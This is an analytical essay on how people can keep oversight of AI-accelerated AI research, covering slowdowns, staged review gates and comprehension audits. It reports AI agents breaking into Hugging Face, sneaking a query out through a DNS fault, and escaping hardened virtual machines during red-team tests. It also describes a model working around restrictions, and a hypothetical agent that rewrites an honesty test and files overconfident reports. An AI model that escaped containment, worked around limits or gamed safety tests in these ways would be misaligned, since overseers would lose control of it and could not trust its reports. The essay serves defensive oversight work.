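A useful trial would report separately how accurate reviewers were when the AI helper was wrong. Average accuracy cannot show this, because it rises whenever people copy a helper that is better than they are. Researchers could also plant errors in some of the AI-written summaries, then compare reviewers who had AI help with reviewers who did not. Bowkis and colleagues propose a version in which one team has an agent hide errors in a set of papers and another team uses agents to look for them. The planted errors should be rare, because people who expect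 to be misled half the time will be more suspicious than they would be at work.

The organisers must know the right answers, which is difficult in a field where experts disagree. They could use questions that a specialist can settle but the reviewers cannot, or finished research that appeared too late to be in the helper's training data. Both methods provide known answers, but they may leave out questions that specialists themselves get wrong.

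Another sign of understanding is being able to apply what one has learned to a new question. Carro and colleagues tested this by asking some judges about a different aspect of the topic from the one they had read about. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the change was not statistically significant, so the trial does not show that the judges had learned anything beyond the answer to the question under debate. The trial may have been too small to detect a modest effect. To test this in AI research, reviewers could read a summary of several experiments and predict the result of another before anyone runs it.

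Reviewers should also say how sure they are, because a good explanation makes people more confident when they are right and less confident when they are wrong, while persuasion alone makes them more confident either way. Debate did fairly well on this measure, since judges who were very confident after reading a debate were more likely to be right.

It would also help to question reviewers after taking the AI system away, as some proposals for oral tests of laboratory staff would do. The time this took would have to count as review time. If reviewers needed a week with an AI system to understand a result well enough to pass, and the next model generation started training after two days, the system would have helped them understand the result, but not before training began.

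## Whether slower development would give reviewers enough time

A laboratory can also give reviewers more time by delaying its next model. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic now support some kind of slowdown, and both companies tried one in 2026. Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, reports that Pachocki hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry shares a safety standard. But slowdowns can take several forms, and the most visible kind of delay would do almost nothing for reviewers.

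### What would have to slow down

A developer could release models to the public later, wait longer before using them in its own research, or train models and run experiments more slowly.

Delaying a model's release gives reviewers no extra time if the laboratory is already using the model for AI research. Suppose a laboratory finishes a model in March, immediately uses it for AI research and releases it in September. If research runs ten times faster, a generation that used to take a year takes 1.2 months, so the laboratory could build five more generations before the public saw the first. The delay may even make errors last longer, because customers and outside researchers notice some that staff miss. Holding back a release can still prevent misuse.

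Waiting before internal use gives reviewers more time. The table uses the earlier values in the exposure formula: 12 months per generation at the old pace, a tenfold speed-up and two months to notice an error. It assumes that work on each generation starts only when the previous model is allowed to do research.

| Wait before a model may do AI research | Length of a generation | Overall speed-up | Generations built on an error |
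|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 months | 10 | 1.7 |
| 14 days | 1.7 months | 7.2 | 1.2 |
| 60 days | 3.2 months | 3.8 | 0.63 |
| 90 days | 4.2 months | 2.9 | 0.48 |
| 9 months | 10.2 months | 1.2 | 0.20 |

The actual effect would be smaller because a laboratory would continue its research with older models during the wait. Errors can also spread even if the new model isn't used. In the honesty example, holding back Agent 1 would keep its overconfident reports out of the research on Agent 2, but the developer could still train Agent 2 against the same flawed test.

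Slower training and research would limit both routes, since fewer models would be trained against the test before anyone noticed the flaw. Reviewers would also have less new work to read each week.

### Slow adoption outside the laboratory

Some critics think the pace of AI research matters much less than this. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal technology", like electricity, and that people can stay in control of it without drastic measures. They distinguish inventing AI methods from developing products and from the spread of those products through society, which usually takes decades. Electric generators had little effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their factories to benefit from electricity.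 In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but this use came to at most 3.5% of work hours.

Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, partly because developers could expand each round of testing only as far as was safe. Narayanan and Kapoor think most of AI's risks come from deployment, so they do not consider the speed of progress in methods directly relevant to AI's impact.

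This argument is a good one for hospitals, courts and factories, but it is much weaker inside an AI laboratory. A laboratory that sets a model to work on its successor has already deployed it, among people who understand the technology and need little persuading. *OpenAI, 자동화 연구 인턴 목표 달성 발표와 함께 공개한 사내 측정치* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of OpenAI's internal figures, shows how fast adoption can be there. The median researcher's use of agents rose from zero in the first week of January to more than $600 worth a day by August. Harm can also reach outsiders before any product is released to them, as happened when agents in OpenAI's tests broke into Hugging Face.

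Narayanan and Kapoor's own example of a sepsis prediction tool illustrates the difficulty. The tool, developed by the health software company Epic, performed well in internal validation but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, but a prediction is useful only if it comes before that. Use in hospitals exposed the flaw because it tested the tool independently. A model used only for AI research may never face such a test. Its developer could expand internal use in small steps, as the makers of self-driving cars did with their cars, but slow adoption elsewhere would not force it to.

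### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI's pauses are small natural experiments in slower development. The first followed the Hugging Face intrusion. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the company announced it on 18 August. Park dates the pause from 20 July to 6 August and explains that it covered reinforcement learning on models intended for release. Other research continued. OpenAI used the time to harden its research environment, have testers attack it, and extend its monitoring. Some of the paused work then restarted under tighter controls, while the rest stayed on hold.

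The extra monitoring uses about 20% more computing, according to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). If computing power limits the pace of the affected work, that would slow it by about a sixth for as long as the monitoring runs.

OpenAI paused again on 20 September, this time stopping training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* explains that a research model had gained limited internet access. The second pause began about six weeks after the first ended, so the checks made during the first pause had not prevented another breach.

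OpenAI then built an offline environment for training frontier models and used its strongest models to attack the environment's barriers. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists what these models found, including escapes from hardened virtual machines (simulated computers that isolate a program), new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported that OpenAI restarted reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced systems after tightening security.

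OpenAI used the time for checks that found real problems. But containment is unusually easy to check, because an agent either gets out or does not, so the findings are weak evidence that another 11 days would help reviewers spot a mistaken inference in a safety study.

Restricting one group of models may also not slow development much overall, because a company can move the computing to other models. On 7 August, after signs that GPT-6 Astra might have reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking ability, the company placed extra security and monitoring limits on that model family alone. OpenAI's September report on research acceleration gives data on a restriction that cut computing on its newest model class by 59.2%, but other models took up about 85% of the computing this freed.

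A restriction like this slows the newest models without slowing research much overall. It may still reduce risk, because staff have had longer to study the older models that do the work instead. But reviewers probably have nearly as much work to check, and a flawed training method developed on an older model can pass to the newest one when the restriction ends.

The pauses cannot show how much extra time helps reviewers. Both were responses to security problems, and OpenAI changed its tools and rules during them, so nobody can separate the effect of extra time from the effects of those changes and of the alarm over security. A better test would compare how many research errors reviewers found each week before, during and after a planned pause.

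### Anthropic's delay and waiting period

Anthropic saw no need to pause in August, but by the end of November it had postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the delay was mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no incident prompted it. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds that the company moved staff to security and monitoring and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

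This delay is closer to what reviewers need than a short halt followed by a return to full speed. It holds back a whole model generation. Anthropic says it will extend the delay if its progress on safety and security is unsatisfactory in January, though the company will judge that progress itself.

Anthropic also adopted an experimental 14-day waiting period between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, had recommended 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times attributes the difference to the pressure to keep pace with competitors. Amodei says the period may grow.

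At present, a 14-day wait would reduce the exposure only slightly. In November, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. If that shortened a 12-month generation to six months, a two-week wait would lengthen the generation by about 8% and lower the exposure from 0.33 to 0.31 generations. The same wait would matter more if generations became much shorter, but the exposure in the table would still be 1.2. A 60-day wait would bring it well below one.

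### Proposals for a coordinated slowdown

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, argues for measures that go beyond what one company can do alone. Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because models were too weak to show the deception and rule-breaking that researchers needed to study. Current models do show these behaviors. He believes developers could greatly reduce the risk if they gained an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities and spent it on alignment.

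His plan is also a list of Anthropic's conditions for a coordinated slowdown. Outsiders must be able to verify the slowdown, so Anthropic committed to giving independent evaluators access similar to its employees'. Frontier companies in democratic countries must agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Governments would have to help, because some of these agreements are legally difficult for competitors to make. The United States would then seek coordination with China while keeping its controls on chip exports.

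In November 2026, Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that US law include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which models build better models without human guidance. He rejected a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable.

In August, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, published *How to pace the US frontier*. The simplest option it describes is a temporary ban on improving frontier models. The government could enforce the ban by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve outside customers.

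A second option would let some research continue. Companies would have to spend at least 70% of their computing on outside customers and 25% on safety research whose code and results they publish, leaving 5% for capability research. The publication requirement is meant to remove the incentive to label capability research as safety research, since competitors could use the results too. AI Futures Project still assumes that the safety research would advance capabilities as much as spending another 5% of computing on capability research would.

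*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an example in which a company spends 66% of its computing on capabilities. Suppose the company cut that share to an effective 10%. If research speed were proportional to computing, a tenfold speed-up would fall to 1.5-fold, and the exposure would fall from 1.7 generations to 0.25. The actual reduction would be smaller, because a company would drop its least useful experiments first.

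The effect would also wear off, because a fixed percentage allows more research every year as companies add chips. If a company's computing doubled every seven months, 10% of the new total would equal 66% of the original after about 19 months. A regulator that wanted to preserve reviewers' time would have to keep lowering the percentage or limit the total amount.

The third option is a mandatory lag, under which companies could use a model for AI research only some months, perhaps nine, after it finished training. In AI Futures Project's modelling, a lag allows faster progress than the computing limits at lower capability levels and slower progress at higher ones, where mistakes are more dangerous. Companies would also probably release models before using them for research, so outside users could find errors while reviewers still had time to act. People who doubt that AI will greatly speed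 up research have less reason to object, because they would expect the lag to slow research only slightly.

The group would prefer a limit on risk, if governments could carry it out well. Independent assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the company would have to stay below a threshold. The group's example is about 1% a month, which it admits is enormous. Three companies at that level for 18 months would together have about a 42% chance of causing such a catastrophe. A risk limit would reward safer methods as well as slower ones, but assessors who shared a false assumption could approve a dangerous company. A lag is cruder, but it gives people time even when every assessment is wrong.

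A draft bill in the US Congress, the SAFE AI Act, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes it as a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and says most of its measures would take 18 months to start. In November, METR found that the length of task a model can complete was doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow about 32-fold in those 18 months, so the government might get this power only after it was most needed.

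Legislation would at least change who sets the pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to trusting Amodei to set it when his company is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI also argues in its blueprint for a federal framework that no single laboratory should decide the pace. Both points are sound, but a company can still slow its own work while it waits for a law.

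### If rivals do not slow down

A company that waits may lose its lead to one that does not. Amodei considers six weeks a substantial delay because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A shared rule would remove much of this risk, but agreement is hard to reach. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reported in October that Sam Altman had explained to OpenAI's staff three proposals under discussion in the industry. It predicted that the company would discover how difficult a joint plan would be.

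A US rule slowing AI development would leave Chinese companies free to continue. AI Futures Project estimates that US companies lead by four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if US companies stopped, because Chinese companies learn so much from US models and algorithms. US companies also cannot yet protect their models from theft by a determined state. If they raced ahead with poor security, China could steal the results soon afterwards, so a slower company that improved its security might end up with a larger lead.

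A one-year delay spread over ten model generations would give reviewers just over five extra weeks for each. AI Futures Project would therefore use most of the delay after AI can fully automate software engineering, when the risks are greater and capable models can help with safety research. Waiting until then is also risky, because a government could change its mind or recognise too late that AI has reached that point. The group's members disagree about whether to slow down sharply now, but all of them support trying moderate limits first.

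An international agreement to slow AI development could give reviewers years of extra time. Anthropic argues that the United States is most likely to engage China successfully on safety if it keeps its advantage in computing power. The Institute for Progress, a US policy research group, recommends using existing talks between the two governments to write joint guidelines and prepare ways of verifying compliance. That work takes time, so it has to start before either government decides to slow down.

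### Whether anyone could verify compliance

Dean and Larsen describe how an auditor could check whether a company is complying with limits on computing. The company would record every job on its chips, including who started it, which model and data it used, and how long it ran. People and AI classifiers would sort the jobs into capability research and other uses. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 projects chosen at random from the other uses. An outside auditor would verify the totals and descriptions.

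They concede that this basic method would fail against a company with strong reasons to cheat, which could run research on somebody else's chips or misclassify capability work. With further safeguards, they think auditors could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all computing, the error would be tolerable under their own example of a slowdown, which leaves 20% for capability research, but too large under AI Futures Project's limit, which permits only 5%.

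With a lag, an auditor would not need to measure every job's share of computing, but would still have to decide when a model was assisting AI research. Asking a new model to fix a spreadsheet probably would not break the rule and asking it to fix a training program probably would, but many cases would fall between these. The auditor could start with clear cases, such as agents that write most of a laboratory's code, which would be hard to hide from someone with access similar to an employee's.

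### The cost of waiting

Delay also harms people. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Computing limits would preserve some of AI's benefits, since companies would have to devote more of their chips to customers using existing models. But patients who need a discovery that only a stronger model could make would still have to wait.

Delay could also hold back safety research. OpenAI points out that an automated AI researcher can also work on alignment, and a stronger one may do it better. Anthropic's waiting period allows for this by covering only research aimed at capabilities. But Bowkis and colleagues see the problem in safety research itself. If Agent 3 may rewrite the honesty test on its first day because that counts as safety work, the wait does not protect the test that later assessments depend on. A narrower exemption would let a new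 model look for faults in existing safety studies immediately, but require a person to check any new test or conclusion before other work relied on it.

The hardest objection to answer from the evidence of 2026 is that reviewers might not use the extra time well. At both companies, much of the published work was on security, which was urgent and produced results that managers could count. Reviewers who spend three weeks rereading a safety study and find nothing have no such results to report, and researchers will keep producing new studies in the meantime. Extra time helps reviewers only if the laboratory also sends them fewer new results or adds more reviewers.

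How long the wait should be depends on how quickly reviewers find errors. If they find most of the serious ones in the first few days and almost none in the second week, 14 days may be enough for the kinds of error they know how to recognise. If they are still finding serious errors on the last day, the wait is too short. Anthropic could measure this during its own waiting period by recording when reviewers find each error.

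## Whether review at fixed stages keeps human judgment in charge

Extra time for review achieves little if the work goes ahead whatever the reviewers conclude. Under staged review, a laboratory can't start the next stage until its work passes a check. If the work fails, the laboratory has to fix the problem or stop.

### Gates from experiment to release

Each checkpoint of this kind is a gate. A laboratory could put gates at four points in its work and ask for different evidence at each:

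| Before the laboratory | Reviewers could ask for |
|---|---|
| Builds on an experiment | The data and code, the number of methods tried, and a repeat on fresh data |
| Starts a large training run | Results from smaller runs, an account of what the graders reward, containment tests, and conditions for stopping |
| Lets its staff use the model | Tests of alignment and of how easily people can monitor the model, then a limited trial |
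| Releases the model | Misuse tests, outside testing, and a review of alerts from internal use |

Reviewers need to set the pass mark before they see the results. Otherwise a team that has spent months on a model may find reasons to excuse a bad score.

The earliest gate matters most for errors like the one in the honesty example. The flawed test caused harm because people accepted it as a measure of honesty before any model had trained against it. A review of Agent 1 just before internal use would have relied on the same test and passed the model. But a laboratory runs far more experiments than large training runs, so reviewing every experiment would be very slow. It would be faster to review only results that other work will depend on, such as a new metric, grader or safety test.

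At the later gates, a developer can set out its evidence as a safety case. The argument has to change as models improve, according to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024). If a model is weak, the developer can use capability tests to argue that the model could not cause a catastrophe. Once a model has dangerous abilities, the developer has to argue that safeguards would prevent harm or that the model would not use those abilities to cause it. Testers can check a safeguard by attacking it, but it is much less clear how to test whether a model would choose to cause harm.

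The 2024 paper described the methods for writing such cases as early-stage. Two years later, OpenAI's guidelines for training runs covered technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents, but the company presented the guidelines as initial and expected them to change.

### OpenAI's three stages in practice

An OpenAI model can move from research to staff use, or from staff use to release, only after a safety review of both the model and its safeguards, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese account of OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. If the evidence falls short, the company may stop training or withhold the model.

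OpenAI contains its models during research because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. Once staff start using a model, it can reach the internet and the company's internal messages, source code and infrastructure. Before giving staff access, OpenAI therefore tests the model's alignment and monitorability, partly by replaying records of past coding sessions to see how it behaves. Before a release, OpenAI runs further tests, reviews alerts from the period of staff use, and brings in outside testers for its most capable models.

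A group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group may review decisions at each stage, and a board committee oversees them. Under the company's 2025 framework, the group only makes recommendations, which senior leadership can reject. Senior leaders therefore have the final say at each stage, and they are also the people who most need the company to keep up with its rivals.

The breach that led to OpenAI's second pause shows how people respond under time pressure. An agent in a training task got a question out to an external chatbot through a fault in the system that looks up internet addresses. According to 日本時事新聞, monitors detected the breach within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work did not stop for another two and a half hours. OpenAI now has a central control that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and work stops automatically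 if monitors detect internet access. These changes shorten the response to a breach that a monitor can recognise, but a person still has to decide whether a doubtful safety study justifies ordering a halt.

Tests at a fixed stage can also miss failures that appear later, when the model is in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, built to work alone for long periods, that showed new kinds of failure during limited staff use. It sometimes worked around restrictions, and a series of steps that each looked acceptable could add up to something nobody would have approved. The earlier tests had not covered these failures. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, added a monitor that follows a whole session, and then restored limited access.

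The limited trial worked as a second checkpoint, which is a good reason to keep each stage small. The evidence for reopening access was narrower. OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had already misbehaved, and the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour and missed only cases the company judged minor. This was a fair test of the fixes for known failures, but weak evidence about failures the company had not yet seen.

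### Capability thresholds

Some gates apply only once a model is capable enough. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts nine companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, whose policies set capability thresholds. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the High threshold restricts a model's use, and the Critical threshold also restricts its development. This difference matters for AI that does AI research, because an error can pass to the next model without any public release.

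A threshold works only if somebody can tell when a model has crossed it. OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement depends partly on how fast models are improving, which a company learns only after the improvement has happened. One researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues thought precise definitions also had a drawback, saying that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk itself (quoted in Bodkin and colleagues).

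Thresholds also go out of date. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that by August 2026, OpenAI considered its original framework, written largely in December 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack on their own. It is sensible for a company to rewrite its rules after learning something new, but it is also changing them just as they begin to restrict it. Having an outside body approve the changes could make this safer.

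### Comprehension audits

A person can sign off every stage without understanding the work. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher known online as roon, who wrote that staff have "really no choice but to ask another astra" to read what one copy of the GPT-6 Astra model has produced. Another OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more. If the person who approves a result has seen only one model's account of another model's work, the approval adds very little human judgment.

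Lin and colleagues (2026) propose that oversight becomes empty when human understanding falls below a minimum level, which they call the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. They recommend checking periodically whether people are above this threshold when they cannot use AI, and correcting the organisation's practices if they are not. They do not specify how an AI laboratory should apply this general principle.

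Bodkin and colleagues propose applying the principle through a comprehension audit, in which independent auditors question the people responsible for a piece of research and can halt releases that depend on it if nobody understands it well enough. No laboratory has piloted the scheme, so everything below describes an untested design.

The auditors have the technical knowledge of expert staff and work inside the laboratory for months. They follow its training runs, experiments and code changes, and choose contributions to examine. A contribution is a unit of work, such as a completed experiment or a change to a training method, and may consist of hundreds of agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted its results is accountable for all of it, no matter how much of it AI did.

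Auditors prepare without telling the contributors, then call a meeting at short notice so that nobody has time to cram. The meeting might last up to 90 minutes. Contributors explain what the work does, why they designed it that way, how it can fail and what the results mean. They may use AI to find and display material, but not to analyse it or answer questions, and they must say if they learned an answer only after finishing the work. No single person has to know everything, but at least one contributor must be able to answer questions about each important aspect.

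The grades have consequences:

- **Pass.** Work continues, perhaps with optional recommendations.
- **Conditional pass.** Contributors have a gap in a less critical area and must close it by a deadline.
- **Failure.** All use of systems that depend on the contribution, including internal testing, must pause until auditors verify that people understand it. One critical gap is enough.

If the meeting does not take place in time, the work goes on hold, as it would after a failure. Contributors can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in force during the appeal. After repeated failures, a whole unit can lose its authority to release systems and have to withdraw earlier releases. Individuals face no discipline, because people who fear punishment have more reason to rehearse or conceal.

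Nuclear operators and pilots already have to pass examinations that test whether they understand what they run. But engineers know the principles behind a reactor, whereas nobody can fully explain why a large model behaves as it does. The scheme therefore does not require contributors to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour. They must deeply understand a contribution's design, code and research process, but need only good familiarity with its findings and the analysis of results.

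That division may be backwards for the errors that matter most here. A team could know every line of its code and still draw a mistaken conclusion about a model's honesty, because that is an error of analysis. In the honesty example, the first test might have passed an audit, since its designers could have explained it very well. Agent 3's replacement test would probably have failed, because asking how it treats "I am not sure" could have shown that nobody knew.

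### What a sample of audits can find

Laboratories produce too much work for auditors to examine all of it. If a share p of contributions would fail an audit, and auditors choose n of them at random, the chance that they find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose 10% would fail. Each audit then has a 90% chance of finding nothing wrong, and the chance that 22 in a row find nothing is 0.9²², or about 10%. So 22 audits have about a 90% chance of finding at least one failure. The first three rows below come from Bodkin and colleagues, and the same formula gives the last two.

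| Share that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance | Audits for a 90% chance | Audits for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,302 | 4,603 |

At 90 minutes each, 22 audits take 33 hours of meetings, which a large laboratory could easily fit into every quarter. If only one contribution in 1,000 would fail, auditors need about 2,300 audits for the same 90% chance of finding at least one failure. That is almost 3,500 hours of meetings, or nearly two working years for one team, not counting preparation.

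The figures depend on auditors recognising every failure. If they recognised only half, a true failure rate of 10% would look like 5%, and they would need 45 audits instead of 22. A clean record also doesn't rule out frequent failures, because if one contribution in eight would fail, 22 random audits would still all pass about 5% of the time.

Random audits can therefore detect a general loss of understanding, which is the scheme's main purpose, but they easily miss a single critical error. If one contribution in 1,000 has a serious gap, 22 audits have only about a 2% chance of including it. Warning signs such as hurried review would help auditors choose what to check. But even if they could pick out a tenth of the work that contained half of the serious gaps, they would need about 460 audits within that tenth to have a 90% chance of finding one. A laboratory would do better to audit every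 metric and grader on which its safety assessments depend, and to sample the rest.

### Work between the gates

Agents keep working between reviews. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in research tests, so a review just before staff started using them would have come too late. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reports a broader complaint from Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who have written with leading researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. They said that many times "internal safeguards have not been deployed".

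Company rules have often focused on models released to the public. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to released models, and to internal use only in some cases, where a model might get around oversight. OpenAI's November rules go further, and the company now monitors all internal use in which models have access to tools. Such monitoring is a good response to the risk that a model breaks out or steals data. But a monitor that looks for forbidden actions usually won't catch an honest agent misreading its results.

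In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposes a stricter check before a model is used for AI research. The developer would file a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, with an auditor. For a fixed period afterwards, starting at 10 days and perhaps rising to 90, the developer could use that version only for safety testing. The hash would stop a company from testing one version and using another. But the company could keep training the model during the wait, so a flawed grader could keep shaping it.

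The other proposal would reverse the usual order by putting public release before internal research use. Brinton argues in *If it's not safe for the public* that laboratories should use only publicly released models for their own AI research. Outsiders could then examine a model before a laboratory used it to help build its successor. But the rule might also push a company to release a model that it would otherwise hold back for fear of misuse.

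Comprehension auditors could choose work from any point in the research, which narrows this gap, but they could still miss a secret project. Bodkin and colleagues think the risk is limited because frontier research needs a great deal of computing power, and laboratories already track who uses it. This argument is persuasive for large training runs, but a small study that everyone later relies on may need hardly any computing power.

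### Who chooses and pays the auditors

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The agreement carries out the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that the companies signed with President Trump in September. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

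OpenAI has already admitted four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, to assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* set out protocols for this work, covering disputes, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. The protocols also provide for discussions with employees, which auditors would need in order to test understanding. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic includes such a test in its promise of access for independent evaluators.

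An auditor who depends on a laboratory for income, or for permission to return, has a reason to overlook a failure. There are few frontier laboratories, so an auditor who loses one client may struggle to find another. Bodkin and colleagues reply that the law could require audits and prevent laboratories from choosing their own auditors, with a separate board checking the auditors' work. This is the right remedy, but a voluntary agreement cannot impose these rules. OpenAI supports two California bills that could help. SB 813 covers independent safety assessments, and AB 1405 covers standards for AI auditors.

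Compulsory audits would also need enough qualified people. An auditor must understand frontier research well enough to question those who do it, and laboratories compete to employ the same experts. If auditors use AI to keep up with the volume, they may share the blind spots of the researchers they examine. The design lets auditors use AI to prepare but requires them to defend every opinion from their own understanding, which further limits how many audits they can do.

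### Gates under competition

Competition may weaken a review stage even if no one abolishes it. Managers can shorten the check, lower its pass mark, or decide that a release does not depend on the work that failed the check. Each decision may look reasonable, particularly when a rival has just released a better model. Anthropic's short waiting period shows that this pressure affects even a company that asks for limits.

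Laboratories do sometimes accept the disadvantage of pausing, as OpenAI has. OpenAI also wants common rules, so that a company that pauses does not simply lose ground. Its *Building standards for the next phase of AI* calls for shared measurements and incident reports, and lists keeping people involved in the self-improvement loop as a main aim. A later proposal would require developers to show at successive capability thresholds that their safeguards were adequate before going further. The first check would assess how well people can monitor a model, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The proposal does not yet set the threshold or define what counts as passing, and companies under pressure will argue hardest over those two points.

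Regulators could test whether a review stage had become a formality by planting a few unsound contributions each year, known only to the outside auditors, and publishing how many the reviewers stopped. If most got through, the company could hardly say its reviewers were in charge.
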